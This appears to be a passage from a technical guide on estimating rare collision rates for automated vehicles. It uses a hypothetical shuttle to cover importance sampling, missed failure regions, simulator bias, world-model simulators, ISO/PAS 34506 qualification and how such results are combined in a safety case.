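These comments come from one company, and the practitioners were reacting to workshop summaries rather than trying the methods. Reducing the number of parameters is the obvious response to their main objection, but it narrows the conditions that the estimate covers. The shuttle estimate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ applies only to encounters with one pedestrian and fixed light and road surface, and the operator needs separate evidence that varying these conditions would not raise the collision rate.

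## Checking a rate estimate for missed failure regions

The estimate of $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ for the shuttle came from 10,000 tests in region A, where someone steps out less than 8 metres ahead. Suppose the developers have since repaired the slow-walker fault, but the shuttle has another weakness that no search has found. When a jogger crosses 12 to 20 metres ahead, the software sometimes predicts the wrong path and brakes too late. Call these encounters region B, and suppose the shuttle never fails outside A and B.

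| Region | Share of encounters | Collisions within the region | Contribution to the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | 4% | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| B (missed) | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Both | | | $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The true rate is six times the estimate and more than twice the operator's limit of $10^{-5}$. But the 95% interval, from $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$, is entirely below the limit because it reflects only the tests in A.

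### Why the usual checks can look healthy

Testers often judge an importance sampling estimate by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of test $i$, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ drops when a few tests carry most of the weight. In region A all the weights are equal, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 10,000, the maximum. Another check is whether one heavily weighted failure dominates the estimate, but each of the 400 collisions contributes only 0.25%. Repeating the campaign doesn't reveal a missed region either, because every repetition samples the same region and gives a similar estimate.

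The average weight of all the tests, including those without a collision, is a better check. It should be close to 1 if the tests cover the whole profile. For the tests in region A it is 0.0001, so they left out 99.99% of real encounters. The average can't show whether the shuttle fails in any of those encounters.

An estimate can also be wrong when the sampling distribution covers every failure but almost never draws some of them. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, warn that the sample variance can then look reliable even though the tests have missed the most likely failures. They show that with too few tests, the estimate approaches the probability of only some of the failures. The number of tests needed to correct this grows exponentially with the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the true distribution of failures,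 and a tester who has missed a region can't calculate that mismatch.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, using a system with failures on two sides. Suppose a disturbance has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the disturbance is above 4 or below −3.6. A tester who knows only about the upper failures draws 10,000 disturbances from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimated failure probability will be close to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 2%. The true probability is $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$, again six times as high. The estimate is unbiased in theory, but each draw has only about a 1 in 70 trillion chance of falling below −3.6.

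Their experiments produced the same error. On an artificial problem with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method found only one when it used a single bell-shaped distribution. It underestimated the failure probability by about half, yet its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A form of subset simulation gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell-shaped distributions, but in a real test nobody would know in advance how many to use.

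Comparing different methods can expose such errors. Arief and colleagues didn't know the true crash rate when they simulated one car following another. The cross-entropy method gave a stable estimate with a single distribution but a higher estimate with 64 distributions, which suggested that the first estimate was too low. Agreement between different methods is therefore better evidence than agreement between repetitions of one method, although different methods could still all miss the same region. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) lists diagnostics for such underestimation as future work.

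### Adding random draws from the profile

The standard remedy, which statisticians call a defensive mixture, is to add random draws from the profile, as in the earlier plan of 9,000 tests from region A and 1,000 from the whole profile. But only 2% of campaigns that follow this plan will include a collision from region B.

When one appears, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about $10^{-3}$, roughly forty times the true rate. That one collision accounts for more than 99% of the estimate, so the largest-weight check now gives a warning. An operator might dismiss the result as a fluke and repeat the campaign, which would have a 98% chance of producing the same reassuring estimate as before. But the collision is the campaign's most useful result, because it shows the developers where to look for the missed failures.

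The mixture also scores worse on the usual checks. The effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 1,000, and the largest weight rises from 0.0001 to 10. An assessor who compared the two designs on these measures would therefore prefer the other design, even though it cannot find region B.

The operator needs about 150,000 draws from the profile, or 52 days of simulation on one machine, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision from B. But the operator can only calculate that number after learning about B, so until then the number of draws has to be based on the limit in the claim. Region A may already account for $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ of that limit, the top of its interval, which leaves $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for all other encounters. To show with 95% confidence overall that those encounters stay within this allowance, the operator needs about 660,000 random draws without a collision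 outside A.

That is more than twice the 300,000 clean encounters that the operator would need without importance sampling, but the extra tests make the result less dependent on luck. With about 10% more draws as a margin, a shuttle that fails only in region A would nearly always pass, whereas it would pass the 300,000-encounter test 30% of the time.

Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound for defensive mixtures. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the tests comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the profile, no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $n$ tests, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

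$$P_{\text{fail}} \leq \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term does not depend on the test results, so the bound stays conservative even if every test missed a failure region. For the shuttle's mixture, $W$ is 10, and at 95% confidence the last term alone is 0.0086. The bound is valid but 860 times too high to support the claim. Reducing the last term to $10^{-5}$ would take 8.6 million tests with this mixture, or 860,000 if they all came from the profile.

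The bound is more useful when failures are common. For the simulated quadrotor, a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a standard method. Direct simulation estimated the failure probability at about 1.37%.

Renganathan and Booth also mix in draws from the profile, but their guarantee that the method will reach every failure region holds only as the number of tests grows without limit. Two of their experiments used 100 rounds of five tests. If the share of profile draws is 30% divided by the square root of the round number, only about 28 of those 500 tests come from the profile. Those 28 would have a 0.06% chance of including a collision from region B, so finding B would depend almost entirely on the surrogate.

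### Upper bounds from a learned failure region

Arief and colleagues' method treats every encounter as a possible failure unless test results rule it out. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a test fails, every test at least as extreme in all parameters also fails. So if a test passes, every test that is no more extreme in any parameter also passes.

Suppose the shuttle stops from 20 km/h for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. Under this assumption, it would also stop from any lower speed and at any greater distance. If only these two parameters varied, one test would rule out 59% of the parameter space. The method uses this reasoning as follows:

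1. Run a first batch of tests, for example with the cross-entropy method, and record which ones fail.
2. For each test that passes, mark all milder tests as safe. The remaining space is an outer approximation, meaning a region that contains every real failure and probably many safe encounters as well.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes. Adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies within the space already marked safe. This makes the outer approximation slightly larger but gives it a simpler boundary.
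4. Find the most likely point in each part of the network's failure region, and centre a sampling distribution on each of these points. The network has a known formula, so an optimiser can find them all.
5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the network's failure region. This needs no further simulations, because the network determines which points belong to the region.

The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling error. Missing a failure region in the first batch only makes the bound less precise, because the method still counts that region as a possible failure.

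In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues extended the work. In a random-walk problem, their upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. For the car-following test, they report that about 1,000 runs could show whether the crash rate was below $10^{-8}$ in under seven minutes, compared with 3.7 months for direct simulation. The tested car followed a standard driving formula with no learned components.

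Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) compared several versions in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. In one experiment, a car cuts in ahead of an automated vehicle while another follows close behind. In the other, a neural network classifies traffic signs in images with added noise. The table shows how many tests each method needed for a relative error of 20% in the first experiment and 10% in the second, and how its result compared with the reference failure rate:

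| Method | Cut-in: tests | Cut-in: result ÷ reference | Signs: tests | Signs: result ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 431,210 | 1.0 | 18.2 million | 1.0 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.3 | 118,370 | 14.3 |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 40,231 | 2.5 | 199,372 | 9.5 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |

If the bound is 14 times the true rate, the shuttle can meet its limit only if its true rate is below about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. If the bound is 2.5 times the true rate, a true rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ is just low enough. Adding parameters loosens the bound, because each passing test rules out less of the space. A test passed at 80% of the way to the extreme in every parameter rules out 51% of the space with three parameters, but only 3.5% with 15.

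Deep Importance Sampling avoids this problem by using the network's ordinary failure region to choose tests, which it then simulates. Its estimates were much closer to the reference, but they are no longer upper bounds, so the method can miss a failure region. In the traffic-sign experiment, it used only the first 100 of a much larger number of likely failure points, and finding those took 72 hours. The ratio of 1.01 in the cut-in experiment looks more precise than it is. The reference came from a million direct simulations, which would include only about 20 crashes at a crash rate of about 2 in 100,000, giving the reference itself a standard error of about 22%.

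The upper bound depends on the monotonicity assumption, which closely resembles the consistency that Li and colleagues found lacking in most of the autopilots they checked. Region B violates this assumption because the shuttle stops for a jogger 10 metres ahead but sometimes hits one 15 metres ahead. After a pass at 10 metres, most of region B could therefore be marked as safe, and the supposed upper bound could be lower than the true rate. Pedestrian speed is also a problem. Earlier versions of the shuttle failed for both sprinters and slow walkers, so neither faster nor slower pedestrians are clearly easier for it to handle.

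Other learned systems may also violate the assumption. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, note that a harder push does not always make a legged robot more likely to fall. In the car-following test, Arief and colleagues supported the assumption by plotting crashes for five of the 15 pairs of parameters. Finding a milder test that fails and a more extreme one that passes would refute the assumption, but not finding them doesn't prove it. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not apply when the assumption fails.

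### Repeatability

If a regulator relies on accelerated tests, two laboratories testing the same vehicle should reach the same result. Capito and colleagues repeated a published importance sampling test 100 times on one simulated vehicle and got 100 different estimates. The number of tests per repetition also varied widely, reaching nearly 90,000 in some. For other vehicles, which generally drove worse, the maximum was as low as 4,000.

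The test stopped once the confidence interval was narrow enough relative to the estimate. This rule is risky when the tests have missed a failure region. With the shuttle's defensive mixture, the interval would usually shrink to within about 10% of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ after 10,000 tests. If that met the threshold, the campaign would stop, most likely before it found a collision in region B.

Differences between repetitions can also change which system looks safer. Capito and colleagues tested two controllers for a simulated walking robot 35 times each. One, a learned controller, usually had the higher estimated risk of falling, but it appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of a test of one controller with a test of the other.

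Their solution fixes the number of tests in advance and rounds each estimate to a grid. A regulator chooses the grid's starting point at random and shares it with every laboratory, so small differences between estimates usually disappear. For each of three controllers balancing a pendulum, 100 repetitions gave identical results. If the sampling leaves out part of the profile, the required number of tests becomes infinite, so the procedure would reject the shuttle campaign that sampled only region A.

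But these results involved very coarse estimates. The pendulum experiment allowed an error of 0.1 in the failure probability and used grid steps of about 0.14, and the robot experiment allowed an error of 0.2. The shuttle claim would need an error of around one in a million. A simpler version of the procedure would take about 82 trillion tests to reach that with 95% confidence and a 60% chance that two laboratories agree. The main version usually needs fewer tests, but its advantage shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller.

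### What an assessor should ask to see

For an estimate such as the shuttle's $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$, an assessor should ask for:

- the sampling distribution and the average weight of all tests, to see how much of the profile they covered;
- the number of random draws from the profile, the failures among them, and the upper limit that these draws support on their own;
- the results of every campaign, including any that the operator set aside, and the stopping rule chosen beforehand;
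- an estimate from a second method that uses a different search and a different family of sampling distributions;
- a trial of the whole procedure on a copy of the software with a planted failure region, whose location and probability the testers don't know;
- for a certified upper bound, the results of a deliberate search for milder tests that fail where more extreme ones pass.

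## Carrying results from the simulator to the real world

The shuttle estimate of $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ came from 10,000 simulated encounters, and the checks for missed failure regions used the same simulator. The operator's claim is about a real street, so the operator also has to show how far the real rate of pedestrian collisions could be from the simulated one.

### Sampling error and simulator bias

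Let $\theta^s$ be the failure probability in the simulator and $\theta^r$ the failure probability on the road, with hats for the estimates that a limited number of tests gives. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts:

$$\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r = (\hat\theta^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat\theta^r)$$

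The first and last terms are sampling errors. More simulations reduce the first, and more road tests reduce the last. The middle term is simulator bias, and reducing it requires a better simulator rather than more tests.

Suppose the simulated shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² but the real one, on worn tyres, brakes at only 4.5 m/s². From 20 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the simulated shuttle stops in 4.2 metres and the real one in 4.5. If this difference turns another 3% of the encounters in region A into collisions, the real collision rate is $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Ten million more simulations would still give an estimate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, with a narrower interval.

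Bias is also a net figure, because errors in opposite directions cancel:

$$\theta^s - \theta^r = P(\text{fails only in simulation}) - P(\text{fails only in reality})$$

If a simulator produces three false collisions per million encounters and misses three real ones, the errors cancel and its collision rate is unbiased. But developers who rely on it will look for some faults that don't exist and overlook some that do. Zhao and colleagues add that false alarms may be tolerable, while missed hazards can be catastrophic.

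The simulator has to be most accurate in region A, where nearly all the estimated risk lies. But only 1 in 10,000 encounters falls in that region, so a shuttle with 200 encounters a day meets one every 50 days. Months of ordinary driving could confirm that the simulator reproduces easy encounters but provide almost no evidence of its accuracy in region A.

### Why a search makes bias worse

An optimiser that searches for small gaps will find encounters where the simulator underestimates the gap. Suppose the smallest real gap is 2 metres in each of 1,000 encounters, and the simulator's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The smallest simulated gap across all the encounters will be about 0.4 metres, and about 23 encounters will have a simulated gap below one metre, which the oracle might count as a near miss. A search keeps those encounters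 and tests variations of them. If the simulator makes similar errors in similar encounters, the variations will look dangerous too.

This problem grows as the shuttle improves. Repairs remove real failures but leave the ones that exist only in the simulator, so false failures make up a growing share of what later searches find. A search also tends to miss encounters that wrongly look safe in the simulator, because they score poorly. Importance sampling corrects neither error, because its weights account for how often an encounter occurs, not for whether its simulated outcome is right.

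Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in simple and detailed simulators, using the detailed ones as the reference. On both driving systems they tested, fewer than one in ten of the simple simulator's failures also occurred in the detailed one. The simple simulator reproduced about a tenth of the detailed simulator's failures on one system and a quarter on the other. Overall agreement was much higher, at 78.5% and 62.3%, because most scenarios passed in both simulators.

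In a test where another car cuts in, six searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 610 scenarios each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many scenarios and found 129 failures on average.

Their combined method, which switches between the two simulators, also missed failures. They took a sample of tests that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, then reran them in the detailed one. Of these, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed.

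### The same tests on a physical car

A detailed simulator can also be wrong, and checking it requires a real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a small-scale car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One used only simulation and another used only real-world driving. In the other two, a real car drove while its software received either fully simulated sensor data or, in the mixed-reality tests, real sensor data with virtual objects added.

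They tested an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system with separate programs for detection, planning and control. In the easier settings, every run passed whichever way they tested. These are the failures in the other settings:

| System and setting | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
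| Modular, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation was too pessimistic in one setting and too optimistic in the other two. For the modular system, the cause was perception, because the simulated depth sensor was too clean to produce the detection errors that occurred in reality. When the researchers gave the planner the true obstacle positions, the real car completed all eight runs.

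The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its turning radius was just under a metre in both directions, while the real car needed 1.1 metres to the right and 1.8 to the left. However, replacing only the simulated motion with a real car made little difference to the failures, while replacing most of the simulated sensor data made a large difference. The match between mixed reality and the real world is encouraging but rests on few runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

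An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), had many more pairs of tests. It compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track. The researchers added effects such as blur, fog and noise to the camera images, then scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed. In 285 pairs of laps, the two cars scored the same in 58%, the physical car scored worse in 27% and the simulated car scored worse in 15%.

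Adversarial images, optimised to fool the networks, gave the opposite result. Of 36 pairs of laps, 20 had matching scores and 16 had worse scores in simulation. The simulator therefore usually made driving look better than it was on the physical car under ordinary disturbances, but worse under adversarial images, so no single correction factor would fit both. Part of the difference may come from training, because each network design was trained separately on simulated and real images.

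Stocco and colleagues found that 25 of 86 tests that passed in simulation failed on the physical car, and that the network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict which ones. Repeating only the more uncertain half on the physical car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. This is a good use of limited track time, but four of the 44 skipped tests were failures, so a tester couldn't count them all as passes. Both studies used small cars at low speed without traffic, and their percentages may not apply to a full-size vehicle.

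### Repeated runs and multiple simulators

A simulated test can be flaky, meaning that it passes once and fails the next time with the same settings. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky results were common in two widely used simulators and frequent enough to change the outcome of randomised testing. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes including physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, where several processes run at once and their order can vary.

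The driving software can also behave differently between runs. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Baidu's Apollo were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo does not always behave the same way. A perfect simulator would not remove this variation, and a real car running Apollo would show it too.

With flaky results, the failure indicator $I(x)$ becomes a probability $\pi(x)$, the chance that a run of scenario $x$ ends in failure:

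$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_D \pi(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Scenarios drawn at random from the profile still give a correct estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, even if each is run only once. Discarding failures that don't recur would make the estimate too low. If the shuttle fails in one out of ten runs of a scenario, it has a 35% chance of passing ten reruns in a row, and the original failure would then be discarded.

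Using several simulators can help separate faults in the vehicle from faults in a simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a 70-metre road with three bends on which the same lane-keeping system passed in one simulator and failed in two others. The study's method, MultiSim, runs each scenario in two or more simulators during the search and favours scenarios that look dangerous in all of them. On average, 70% of the failures it found held across simulators, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. Digital siblings, an earlier method from *Two is Better Than One* (2023) that searches separately in two simulators and then merges the results, reached 65%.

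Counting only the failures that two simulators agree on suits a search for defects but can make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose one simulator shows 40 collisions in a set of random encounters, another shows 60, and 25 encounters end in a collision in both. Developers would do well to investigate those 25 first. An operator who wants a cautious estimate should count all 75 encounters with a collision in either simulator, because a collision that only one shows might also happen in the real world. Even 75 could be too few if both simulators use the manufacturer's braking figure, because both would then miss collisions caused by worn tyres.

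### Learned simulators

Some newer simulators are world models that generate video. The model takes the current camera image and the vehicle's next action and produces the images that should follow. Engineers don't have to program roads and physics by hand, but they have no explicit braking equation to check against a real vehicle.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that models that generate simulated driving scenes learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, who rarely make some of the manoeuvres that a driving system under test might choose. The model then has to guess what would follow, and its images can look realistic even when the guess is wrong.

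They compared two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, on 400 clips. Each clip came with a command for one of eight manoeuvres:

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Clips that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Time until the average path error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was closer to real footage by the measure used, but Epona followed commands better (guessing would match the command 12.5% of the time). The results show that realistic video is not enough to qualify a simulator. Two models are too few to show how often realism and accuracy diverge, however, and the clips came from different sources. Vista's were taken from an existing benchmark, ACT-Bench, while the researchers generated Epona's themselves.

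Neither model would suit the shuttle. At 20 km/h, the shuttle takes 3.6 seconds to reach a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and neither model stayed within half a lane for that long. Both were also poor at starting and stopping, and the shuttle's tests are about stopping. The real time limits may be shorter still, since Oefinger and colleagues compared the generated paths with the commands, not with how a real car would have moved.

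One proposal sets out five levels of evidence for world models. At the first level, the video must look realistic, and at the second, it must respond to the vehicle's actions. At the third, the developers must state the conditions and duration for which the model is valid, and the model must reject tests outside them. At the fourth, testers can tell the model's failures from the vehicle's. The fifth and highest level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results.

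Robotics researchers have reported strong correlations between simulated and real-world results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight robot-control programs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations when it compared results from the same 20 starting positions per task, although scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality.

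A high correlation is useful for choosing the best of several systems, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. A simulator that showed half of every system's real failure rate would have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) provides measurements that use a conventional simulator as the reference. One world model had a correlation of 0.91 across eight robot-control programs, yet it underestimated the success rates of the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's model reached 0.99, with an average error of 2.8 points. That error is small enough for ranking the programs, but it is 2,800 times the shuttle's permitted collision rate.

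### Comparing simulated and road results

Zhao and colleagues propose a direct check on the rate, called risk-estimation fidelity. The tester chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an error level $\alpha$, and the simulator passes if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\big) > 1-\alpha$$

Their worked example counts near misses as failures, with a tolerance of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and a required confidence of 95%:

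1. The vehicle drives 500 road scenarios drawn from the operational profile and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%.
2. In 2,000 comparable simulations it has 45 near misses, a rate of 2.25%.
3. The rates differ by 1.15 points. The standard error is 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator, which combine to 0.88. A normal distribution with this spread, centred on the observed difference, has 83% of its probability within the tolerance. The simulator fails.
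4. The tester increases the simulations to 4,000 and counts 102 near misses, or 2.55%. The probability rises to 91%, still too low.
5. The developers improve the simulator. It now shows 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and the probability is just above 95%. The simulator passes.
6. The tester runs 50,000 simulations with the improved simulator and counts 1,415 near misses. The estimated rate is 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

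Extra simulations helped little in step 4 because most of the uncertainty came from the road sample. At a simulated rate of 2.55%, even unlimited simulations would have raised the probability only to 92%.

The narrow interval in step 6 covers only the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone place the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and passing the check doesn't make that range as narrow as the simulated one. The improved simulator was also checked against the same 17 near misses as the old one. If developers adjust a simulator until it matches a particular road sample, they need a new sample to find out whether it also matches other road scenarios.

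The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare, because a small road sample will usually contain none. Suppose the shuttle operator observes 500 real encounters. If the collision rate is at the limit of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no collisions is 99.5%. At 100 times the limit, it is still 61%. A record with no collisions would match even a simulator that could never produce one.

The formula would then be misleading. With no failures in either sample, both estimated standard errors are zero, so the simulator passes with 100% probability at any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation fails for rare events. By the zero-failure rule, 500 encounters without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below about 0.6%, a bound 600 times the operator's limit.

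Failing the check is therefore more informative than passing it. A failure suggests that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unusual. To trust a simulator that passes, Zhao and colleagues also want evidence about its physical models and development process, and further comparison with road data after deployment. They leave to future work the Bayesian argument that would combine this evidence.

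### Correcting simulations with real tests

If the operator runs the same encounters in reality and in simulation, the pairs can correct the simulated rate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates. Let $F_i$ and $G_i$ be the real and simulated results of encounter $i$, and $G'_j$ the results of $k$ additional simulations. The estimate of the real rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j$$

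where $\beta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the simulator. With the best $\beta$ and a very large $k$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the real tests alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real tests needed by 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%.

For rare collisions with equal real and simulated rates, $\rho$ is roughly the share of collisions that occur in both. If the simulator reproduces half of the real collisions, the number of real encounters needed to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% falls from ten million to 7.5 million. Luo and colleagues state that rare, extreme outcomes are not the focus of their method. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a related method, prediction-powered inference, to obtain valid confidence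 intervals from an inaccurate simulator. The researchers choose at random which simulated trials to repeat in the real world, because trials picked by a search would not represent the simulator's usual errors.

The shuttle operator needs only an upper limit on the real collision rate, which takes fewer tests. The real rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the probability of a collision that the simulator misses. The simulated rate again leaves an allowance of $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$, this time for missed collisions. Covering the whole profile would again take about 660,000 encounters without a missed collision, but they would have to be real encounters, which would take one shuttle nine years.

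Testing only region A takes far fewer encounters. Because A makes up only 1 in 10,000 encounters, the simulator could miss a collision in 5.6% of the encounters in A without exceeding the allowance. About 65 encounters staged on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian could show that the miss rate is no higher than this, if the operator draws them at random from the profile within A and the simulator misses no collision. They would probably reveal a serious braking error. But they leave no allowance for missed collisions outside A, so the operator would need other evidence that the simulator is right there.

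### Qualification under ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, the first international qualification scheme for virtual test environments. The scheme gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging whether a simulator is credible enough for safety testing. The new UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate this credibility.

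The scheme qualifies an environment at three levels: its performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the shuttle, evidence of performance could include a comparison of simulated and measured braking distances. Evidence about development could include records of how the supplier tests each new version of the simulator. For usage, the operator might show that every test stays within the speeds and weather for which the simulator has been validated.

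The second and third levels cover problems that a comparison of failure rates would miss. A simulator can match 500 road encounters by luck, and even a good simulator gives poor evidence if testers use it for conditions it doesn't model. The standard may still need updating for learned simulators. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, said he hoped to see it extended to the latest simulation methods.

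Qualifying a simulator does not confirm a particular failure rate, because the rate also depends on the software version, the operational profile and the sampling method. A general accuracy requirement does not limit the error in a rare-event estimate either. If an assessor accepted simulated braking within 10% of the measured value, the shuttle's simulator would pass with a deceleration of 5 m/s², although the real shuttle reaches only 4.6 m/s². The number of collisions the simulator misses would depend on how many pedestrians step out at a distance where the simulated shuttle stops in time and the real one doesn't.

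## Writing the results into a safety case

The shuttle operator now has several kinds of results: collisions that searches found, searches that found none, coverage figures, encounters that a surrogate cleared, and a weighted estimate of the collision rate. The safety case has to link them to the claim of at most one collision per 100,000 encounters. Search results are easy to misuse here, because the operator can cite a sound result for a stronger claim than it supports.

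### The strongest claim for each result

The table assumes one fixed software version. Except where it mentions the real shuttle, all the claims are about the simulator.

| Result | Strongest claim | Assumptions | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds a collision that recurs on rerunning | The shuttle fails in this scenario | The scenario is possible and within the ODD, and the oracle is right | The real shuttle stops in the same encounter on a test track |
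| A search of 2,000 tests finds nothing, after finding all 20 planted faults | The shuttle probably has no fault of the kind that this search finds easily | Real faults are as easy to find as planted ones | A restart, a random test or an incident report reveals such a fault |
| Tests cover every category on the ODD list | No listed category went untested | The categories are detailed enough to matter | An incident involves a condition missing from the list |
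| A surrogate clears 990,000 encounters, and a random audit of 3,000 finds no collision | At most about 1 in 1,000 cleared encounters ends in a collision | The audit was random, and nobody has changed the surrogate since | Further random audits find collisions more often than that |
| Weighted tests in region A give a rate of $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | Region A contributes between $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to the failure probability | The profile gives region A the right share of encounters | A street count shows that people step out close ahead more often |

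Region A's assumed share of crossings is hard to check, even with a long street recording. If cameras record 300,000 crossings, only about 30 will fall in region A. The true share could then be as high as 1.4 in 10,000 instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, which would raise the region's contribution from $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

### Spending the allowance only once

None of these results supports the operator's claim alone, so the argument has to add them up. The weighted tests leave an allowance of $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ under the limit. One earlier calculation, which required 660,000 random draws, assigned the whole allowance to simulated collisions outside region A. Another, which required 65 encounters staged on a track, assigned it all to real collisions in region A that the simulator misses. A safety case that cited both calculations would count the same allowance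 twice.

Suppose the operator gives half of the allowance to each source of risk. The permitted 5% chance of error must also cover all three results, so the operator assigns 2.5% to the weighted estimate and 1.25% to each of the others. These splits raise the requirement to about 1.57 million random draws without a collision outside region A, and about 155 staged encounters without a missed collision. At 30 seconds per test, the random draws would take 18 months on one machine or five and a half days on a hundred.

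That budget still has no allowance for errors in the operational profile or for collisions outside region A that the simulator misses. The operator has to cover these with other evidence or make a weaker claim.

### Three views of directed tests

Hamlet and Taylor objected to treating passed partition tests as evidence of reliability. Their position is close to the view that directed tests can refute a safety claim but never support one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was stricter and said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

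Someone who holds this view can point to region B, the joggers whom the weighted tests missed despite a reassuring 95% interval. Adding more kinds of evidence may not help, because restarts, coverage figures and surrogates can seem independent but all miss the same failures.

Arief and colleagues take the more optimistic view that weighted directed tests can bound a failure rate. A defender can reply that random tests in a simulator depend on the same operational profile and simulator, so rejecting weighted tests removes neither source of error. Rejecting them may also leave no practical way to test for very rare failures. An assessor can also recalculate a weighted estimate, which is harder to do with an argument that rests on many kinds of judgement.

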